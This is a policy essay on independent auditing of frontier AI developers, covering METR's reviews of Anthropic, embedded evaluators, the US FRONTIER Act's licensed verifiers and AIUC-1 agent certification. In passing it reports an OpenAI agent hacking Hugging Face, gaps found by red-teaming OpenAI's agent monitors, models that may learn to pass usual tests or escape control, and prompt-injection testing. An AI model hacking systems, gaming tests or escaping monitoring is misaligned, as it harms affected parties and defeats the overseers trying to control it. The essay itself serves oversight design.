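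Rules in other fields often treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. These limits are hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few companies. If all its clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least seven to stay under 15 per cent and ten to keep to 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take clients outside frontier AI.

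They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying for audits. The EU has taken a partial step, since the Commission now picks the notified body for some high-risk systems, but the provider still pays it. Anthropic, by contrast, currently picks its own evaluators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

At the end of 2025, most outsiders who tested frontier models had the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts. One exception was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of them work for METR.

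METR has since shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In February 2026, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development at "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator that sees several companies can notice when one is doing worse than its competitors, which a company's own staff rarely can.

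Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document from August, raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's review of the part on misalignment in these settings came out on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

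Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could not establish that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

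A finding that models are safe because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous should expire quickly. It stops holding when the next model is more capable, even if the company's safeguards stay the same. Similarly, a surveyor who passed a weak hull because the ship had only sailed in calm water would want to know before it crossed the Atlantic.

METR had far better access for two studies that it published on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The finding concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days before publication.

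The other study assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but it also admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

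The October reviewers published without redactions. METR's November team saw more than they did but could show readers less of what it saw. Brundage and colleagues accept this tradeoff as a normal part of auditing, because many details should stay secret and outsiders need someone they trust to look at them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field is not ready for outside audits. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain. But there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a company's training may simply teach a model to do well on the usual tests. Cotra warns that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", but sees a useful role for outside evaluators.

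The history of maritime classification supports part of this argument. Class rules improved because surveyors' findings reached the engineers who wrote the next edition. If METR's most informative evidence stays inside one company, other evaluators cannot check METR's interpretation of it or build a standard on it. Full publication is unrealistic because some details would help competitors or criminals, but a company could still share more with a small group of rival evaluators and let them say publicly whether they agree with the first evaluator.

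### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic changed its terms in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The November studies show how much such redactions can remove.

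The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this step in September and urged other laboratories to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he went further and outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training.

Resident evaluators resemble the surveyors that classification societies send to shipyards, because both see the product while it is being built. A surveyor can examine a weld before it is painted over, and an evaluator can ask about a training run while the staff still remember why they made their choices. Both need to be present regularly. RINA's surveyor, for example, missed part of the *Erika*'s repairs.

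A shipyard surveyor compares the work with approved plans, and the classification society can refuse the certificate if the yard departs from them. METR, by contrast, has no approved plan for how Anthropic should train a model and no certificate to refuse. Its main sanction is a critical report. Amodei's proposed legislation would add some enforcement power, though the government would decide whether to block training.

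In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can remove its evaluators whenever it likes. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

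Anthropic's October terms address only part of this criticism. An evaluator whose report the company cannot suppress is more useful than one who needs its approval. But the company can still end the arrangement, though doing so after a bad report would look terrible. It is also hard to avoid evaluators and company staff knowing each other well when so few people understand frontier models. Shipyard surveyors also spend months alongside the people they inspect, but they can cite published rules when they need to say no.

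### When staff talk to evaluators

An AAL-2 audit includes interviews with staff, so it depends on employees feeling free to answer. A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult that can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

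The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

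Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's account is right without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation. A company must be able to punish employees who leak secrets, but evaluators also need to hear things it would rather keep quiet. Even if the researchers did share more than they were allowed to, employees elsewhere may decide that it is safest to give evaluators short answers.

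It would help if audit contracts defined what auditors may examine and provided for independent mediation of disputes, as Brundage and colleagues propose. For the highest levels, they also want protected channels for whistleblowers. A contract could also name the topics that staff may discuss without asking a manager. An auditor who was refused without good reason would assume the worst, as financial auditors can.

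METR continued to publish work on OpenAI after the dispute. Later in October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents.

### The White House deadline

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that by 31 December each would set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor, both of which would monitor its models. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will also announce by the end of the year how they plan to introduce internal controls, including checks that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. They must have minimum internal standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have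 an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

These dates add deadlines to an accord that the companies signed in September, which listed four commitments without any. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A company can easily hire an auditor in four weeks, but even an AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks once the contract and access are ready. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The auditors could help expose weak drafts, but they could also end up checking whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself. A company could also arguably keep its promise with a narrow review of one product.

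Anthropic works with the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture, a consultancy, and by mid-October it was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. It links these arrangements to the White House accord and says that evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Without repeatable tests, the six companies' results might not be comparable, even if each company hired a competent auditor.

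### Private auditors or public institutes?

Governments already test frontier models. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that leaving audits to the state would concentrate too much power over AI. The small size of the European Commission's evaluation unit supports their point about capacity.

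They do not want a purely private system either. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, while a new body would "audit the auditors". It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse. The new body could send a second team to repeat an audit with the same access. This would be a stronger test than the one used in shipping, where QACE, the body that assesses classification societies, certifies only their procedures.

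The best division of work probably depends on the risk. Public institutes have a clear advantage in testing for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks, where the knowledge needed may be secret and publishing even a test's questions and answers can be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

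Private firms are better placed to check ordinary information security because penetration testers already do similar work for other industries. They could also audit governance, since law and accounting firms have long experience reading records and interviewing managers. Emotional dependence on chatbots is harder to assign to an auditor. California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover it, and companies' own policies cover it only partly, so any auditor would have few standards to apply.

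Neither side has a reliable method for auditing for misalignment yet. That favours using several teams with different approaches over giving the job to one institute or firm. The teams would have to collect separate evidence, or they could all make the same mistake.

Private auditors also have less money to lose. Brundage and colleagues worry that small audit firms will refuse to audit the riskiest systems because they could be sued, much as Lord Steyn feared that classification societies would turn away the ships that most needed a survey. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but oppose any arrangement in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit should have covered. The question of how far to protect auditors from liability also arises in American proposals to license private verifiers.

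Governments could make audits matter more without conducting them. A health service or defence ministry could refuse to buy a frontier system unless an accredited auditor had examined its developer at a stated assurance level. Companies that want those contracts would need an audit, much as shipowners need their ships classed to enter some ports. The rule would not affect a developer that sells nothing to governments, or one that keeps its most capable models for its own use.

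## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private verifiers

Frontier AI companies decide for themselves whether to let auditors in, and no American agency licenses the auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of the US House introduced on 23 July 2026, would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers or systems against safety outcomes set in law.

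### Regulatory markets and private governance

The idea comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. They propose that governments instead set outcomes, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and would lose their licences if they missed the outcomes.

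Flag states do something similar when they authorise several classification societies and let each shipowner pick one. Hadfield and Clark's version depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. The government can count car crashes, but AI catastrophes should be so rare that careless and careful regulators could have the same clean record for years.

The policy researcher Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, would certify developers that opted in, and in return those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers, so they need no incentive to join, and it protects the verifiers from lawsuits instead.

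### From discussion draft to bill

The sponsors took the bill from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. LawAI reports that Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. According to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill came seven weeks after the 269-page draft, which is very fast for Congress.

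The June draft already included licensed verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). It also protected whistleblowers from retaliation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act does not protect them, which is a serious omission because verifiers would rely on interviews with staff who may fear for their jobs.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" but wanted improvements, according to Capitol Releases.

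The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by 9 September. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced another appeal to House leaders on 16 September. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

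### Which developers need a verifier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it. The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
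| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier |

Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

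Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would fall into the lowest tier and would not have to hire a verifier or even write a safety framework. The verifier's work covers models used only internally, but only when the developer earns enough elsewhere to count as very large.

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would make sense if computing gets cheaper and ordinary models pass 10²⁶ operations. But if better methods let someone train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to lower the thresholds.

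Verifiers would look only at catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also requires the model to have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. It does not cover emotional dependence on chatbots or many small harms that add up to a large one.

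### What a verifier would do

An organisation that wants to become a verifier must first send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan sets out the benchmarks, measurements and methods the organisation would use, how it would get developers to correct problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan also names any subcontractors and describes the qualifications of the people who would do the work.

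Verifiers would write many of their own rules, as classification societies do. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, much as IACS sets minimum technical standards for its members, and would have to review the framework regulations every year. But IACS had decades of damaged ships to learn from. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the first regulations on verifiers, in a field that still lacks agreed methods.

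To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular risks, such as biological weapons.

The developer then hires the verifier and must give it timely access to the unredacted documents, staff and systems it requests. This resembles the wider access at the upper AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues. The developer may impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, and the verifier must describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

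Three kinds of warning or report follow:

| | Regular report | Supplemental report | Emergency referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | At least every six months | An earlier finding, recommendation or company statement no longer holds | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Verifier's deadline | Chosen by the verifier, within the six-month limit | Seven days after it reaches that conclusion | 72 hours after it reaches that conclusion |
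| Who receives it | Under Secretary and developer at the same time | Under Secretary and developer at the same time | Secretary of Commerce |
| Developer's reply to the verifier | 14 days | Seven days | None specified |
| Verifier's opinion on the reply | Seven days later | Seven days later | None specified |

One of the bill's best features is that the government and the developer receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress an unfavorable draft or negotiate its wording before officials see it. The lead assessor must also sign the report and certify that it omits nothing important.

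The seven-day rule applies the January audit proposal's idea that a finding should lapse when the system changes. But the seven days start when the verifier concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds, and the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to warn the verifier about changes in advance. Suppose a developer gives a model a new tool on 1 March. The verifier learns of it on 20 March and reaches its conclusion on 10 April. It can submit its report as late as 17 April, 47 days after the change.

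The developer must publish a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days. Federal and participating state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they consider too broad. This would give outsiders more protection than they have now.

The bill does not require developers to publish supplemental reports, though. A favourable report could stay on a company's website for months after the verifier had told the government that its findings no longer held. Classification societies, by contrast, announce publicly when they suspend a ship's class. A public notice that a finding had lapsed could warn customers without helping attackers if it left out the reason.

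The scheme would also start slowly. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the regulations and another three months to license the first verifier, developers would have a further year to hire one, and the first regular report could take six more months:

6 + 3 + 12 + 6 = 27 months after the bill became law

### The annual compliance audit

The verifier assesses whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. Every large developer must also commission a separate compliance audit each year, which checks only whether the developer followed its own framework.

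Suppose a company's framework requires it to test each model for help with biological weapons, and it runs the tests every time. It passes the compliance audit. If the tests are too easy to reveal a dangerous model, the verifier should still conclude that the company's measures are inadequate. (The regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not write an empty one.)

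A compliance auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. It gives its report to the developer, which must publish a redacted version within 30 days. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

The bill applies those two explicit bans to the compliance auditor but not to the verifier, even though the verifier's judgement matters more. It leaves the rules on the verifier's conflicts of interest mostly to regulations. The Under Secretary could add both bans there, but a later Under Secretary could remove them without asking Congress. The bill also doesn't say whether one firm may do both jobs for the same developer.

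### Who can halt a model

Only the Secretary of Commerce, not a verifier, can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers all three tiers of developer, so the Secretary could also act against a laboratory too small to need a verifier.

In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time. The developer can also ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

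Developers would gain some protection too. LawAI had criticised government action that relied on powers never meant for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts can overturn a final order but generally cannot review a provisional one until a final order is issued.

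The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" could cause trouble. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so a model could arguably present one today even if the disaster were years away. On that reading, the Secretary could act early, but an official could also use the power as a pretext to punish a company. On a stricter reading, the Secretary might have to wait until disaster was close.

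The bill requires much less of a developer when a verifier finds a serious weakness that poses no imminent risk. The developer must describe what it has done or plans to do about the weakness, but the bill does not itself require a correction. Instead, it directs the Under Secretary to issue rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without strong rules, a developer could publish its disagreement and keep operating. A shipowner who ignored a condition of class would eventually lose the ship's certificate, and with it the ability to trade, but frontier models have no equivalent certificate.

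### What counts as acceptable risk

Verifiers must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Drug regulators similarly weigh benefits against risks when they approve a medicine with dangerous side effects. This approach is attractive for AI because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk could also keep a model that discovers new medicines off the market. But a patient usually receives both the benefits and the side effects of a drug, whereas the benefits of an AI model may go mainly to its customers and its developer's shareholders while people who have never used it bear much of the risk.

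Very useful models could also be very dangerous and still pass. In an invented example, a model is worth $50 billion a year to society and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is:

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 deaths per year

At $8.7 million per death, the figure that Germany and IACS suggested for shipping, that loss comes to $8.7 billion. The benefits are almost six times larger, so the model's risk is acceptable under the bill's definition.

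Suppose the developer could halve the risk with a safeguard that costs $100 million a year. That is $200,000 for each death averted, far below both thresholds discussed in shipping. A ship designer would have to add a comparable safeguard because risk in shipping must be as low as reasonably practicable, but the AI developer would not have to, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk. Congress could fix this weakness by requiring every safeguard whose cost is proportionate to the risk it removes, in addition to the overall comparison of benefits and risk.

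Nobody can reliably calculate these probabilities for a frontier model, and a developer will usually be optimistic about its product's benefits. The bill does not explain how to value the benefits or whose benefits count. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose between them.

### When a verifier must lose its licence

Under the regulations, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence in six situations:

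- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work
- it lost its independence from the AI industry
- technological change made its methods obsolete
- it failed to meet its legal duties
- models it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation

A verifier can avoid revocation for a failed model if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, as a later defence. Developers would then struggle to tell which recommendations are urgent.

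The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, so the government can find out that a verifier missed something before it leads to a disaster. If a different verifier did the extra assessment and found a danger that the first had missed, the first could lose its licence.

Revocation may be too drastic to use, however. If the country had only three licensed verifiers, losing one would leave its clients looking for a replacement and the other two with more work than they could handle. The European Union had this problem with classification societies and gained the power to fine them as well. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for verifiers.

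### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over losses caused by the catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Wilful misconduct that caused only property loss would not qualify.

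The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other products in a public health emergency. Under that law, wilful misconduct means intentionally acting to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing that there is no legal or factual justification, and disregarding a risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. A verifier that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's guidance would be protected as a matter of law.

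These terms are far more generous than those RINA faced over the *Erika*. The French courts held RINA liable for recklessness, and everyone on board survived, so a rule like this would have protected it completely.

The immunity clause is probably meant to persuade firms to become verifiers, though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* does not mention it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. The bill covers purely financial catastrophes only if they cause over $1 billion in damage, so a single claim could be a thousand times the fee. Few insurers would cover that risk cheaply. Without immunity, the firms most willing to take the work might be those with the fewest assets to lose.

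Immunity could also make verifiers more candid. Without it, they might leave doubts out of their reports for fear that a lawyer would later use those doubts against them. The same fear could lead them to refuse the riskiest developers.

The objection is that verifiers already have a reason to please their clients, and immunity gives them one less reason to be careful. The threat of losing their licences offsets some of this, but only if the government is willing to revoke them.

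This clause gives the developer no immunity, so victims could still sue a company with billions of dollars in revenue. That makes protecting the certifier easier to defend than it would be in shipping, where the owner may be a shell company whose only ship has sunk. Even so, the clause goes further than it needs to. Congress could make verifiers liable for gross negligence up to ten times their fee, the kind of limit DNV long used in its contracts. A verifier paid $2 million for an assessment would then risk $20 million, which would hurt a small firm but should be insurable.

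### Three verifiers and five developers

A verifier would depend on its clients much more than a classification society does. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each pay $4 million a year for verification and three verifiers share the work. Two of the verifiers have two clients each and the third has one:

| | Clients | Revenue | Share lost if one client leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
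| Verifier A | 2 | $8 million | 50 per cent |
| Verifier B | 2 | $8 million | 50 per cent |
| Verifier C | 1 | $4 million | 100 per cent |

If one of Verifier A's two clients paid $12 million and the other $4 million, Verifier A would lose 75 per cent of its revenue if the larger client left. It would probably have to dismiss staff, and those staff would know this while writing their report.

The average IACS member classed almost 4,800 ships at the end of 2024. If every ship brought in the same fees, losing one would cost a society about 0.02 per cent of its classification income, and losing an owner with 100 ships would cost about 2 per cent. Even so, societies needed rules to discourage class-hopping, so a verifier that could lose half its income would need much stronger protection.

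More competition would leave each verifier with fewer clients and make it more dependent on each one. But even a single verifier serving all five developers would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each, which exceeds the 10 to 15 per cent limit common in other fields. Outside clients would help, but if they were AI companies, the verifier might no longer be independent of the industry.

Several of the bill's safeguards are meant to protect verifiers' independence. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and examine the independence of their staff and leaders. The Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the developer and could order another assessment if one looked too favourable. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the number of verifiers and threats to their independence.

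Verifiers would also have some bargaining power. A very large developer that failed to hire one could be fined up to $1 million a day, and a developer that wanted to switch would have few other verifiers to choose from. Dismissing a verifier soon after a bad report would also attract attention.

A developer that quietly let a contract expire a year later might not. The bill does not limit how much of a verifier's income may come from one client, require developers to change verifiers periodically, or restrict switching. An amendment could add transfer rules like those in shipping. The government could also assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on all very large developers, or insurers could choose them, since insurers lose money when a disaster happens.

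In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The point about records is sound because, although developers and verifiers must keep each assessment and its supporting material for five years, the bill does not expressly require a company to record its safety decisions as it makes them. A verifier who arrives six months after a decision may have to rely on managers' memories, which may be incomplete or self-serving.

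### California, Connecticut and Virginia

States have tried milder versions of the same idea. California's SB 813, a failed bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

SB 813 would have given developers a liability shield while letting them choose their certifier. A company that found a lenient certifier would have obtained both an easy assessment and protection from lawsuits by people its product hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lenient verifier cannot give its client that protection. Few companies would volunteer for a strict assessment without some reward, as SB 813's supporters could point out, but a preference in government contracts would be a safer reward than a liability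 shield.

Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification, and Virginia has chosen to study it. A pilot can show whether qualified firms apply, what access they need and how much they charge. It is less likely to show how the firms behave under pressure, because developers that expect to do badly can decline to take part. A study costs less than a pilot, but it can only collect opinions and experience from elsewhere.

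The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office says this clause targets frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A voluntary state scheme might survive because it imposes no duty, and states could still protect children or set conditions for the AI systems they buy. But if the federal verifiers proved weak, a state could not require developers to hire stricter ones.

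### A self-regulatory body instead

A rival proposal would replace competing verifiers with one self-regulatory body, which the AI industry would run under federal supervision. The obvious model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and help fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

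This would largely solve the problem of client dependence. Membership would be compulsory and there would be no competing body, so a developer unhappy with an inspection could not take its fees elsewhere. Inspectors would also see every company, so they could compare safeguards and apply lessons from one to another. If the body could expel a member and the law barred expelled companies from releasing models, it would have the power to stop a company from operating, which the FRONTIER Act's verifiers lack.

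But five developers who cannot threaten to leave could still agree to keep the rules weak. FINRA has thousands of member firms with differing interests, while a frontier AI body might have fewer than a dozen. The largest developers could also keep new competitors out by writing rules that only they could afford to follow. And if the body's tests missed a certain kind of danger, they would miss it at every company, whereas competing verifiers could find each other's mistakes.

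Federal supervision would have to prevent the first two problems, so this model needs a capable agency just as much as the FRONTIER Act does. Two layers of oversight can still fail. FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission both examined Bernard Madoff's firm, and neither uncovered the largest investment fraud in American history.

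## AIUC-1: certification tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding (Fortune, 2025), ties certification to insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or transferring money. An insurer that approved a dangerous model would have to pay claims, up to the limit of its policy, whereas a verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would rarely have to pay for the damage, because the bill protects it from most lawsuits.

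### What AIUC-1 requires

The January 2026 version has 49 controls, or safeguards, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. They address six kinds of risk: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

The process starts with deciding which agents to submit. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, typically begins with the agents that have the most autonomy or the most sensitive data, or that could do the most harm. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's safeguards and help fix them. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

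Testers also attack the agent, looking for false answers, data leaks, unsafe use of tools, and weakness to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or document to hijack the agent. In the last step, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, the auditor checks all the evidence against the standard and sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

Schellman is no longer the only AIUC-1 auditor. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November, and BSI offers the part of the audit that covers policies and processes (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

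A certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must go through technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. If a developer updates its agent every two weeks, quarterly tests examine about one version in six or seven, compared with one in 26 for an annual survey. But Zeltser, an outside reviewer, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A careful buyer should therefore ask for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser also warns that a company can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

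Certified companies include the maker of the coding assistant Cursor, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, and the finance software company BlackLine, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, launched a joint certification in October. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

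Much of the praise for AIUC-1 comes from companies that profit from it. Sensiba, which sells the audits, calls it the "most technically grounded" certification for agents, and says that each agent faces thousands of hostile prompts and that a group of more than 250 security leaders backs the standard. These claims may be true, but a buyer would learn more from the share of applicants that fail and the number of certified agents that later cause a loss.

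### What an insurer gains from an inspection

An insurer knows less about a customer's risks than the customer does. Suppose half of the companies selling AI agents are careful and cause an average of $10,000 each in losses a year, while the careless half cause $50,000 each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $30,000. The careful companies find this too expensive and leave, so the insurer has to raise its price to $50,000 to cover the careless ones that remain.

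A $5,000 inspection that reliably identifies the careful companies solves this problem. The insurer can cover them for $15,000 each, including the inspection. It can also make safeguards a condition of cover, which deters customers from becoming careless once insured.

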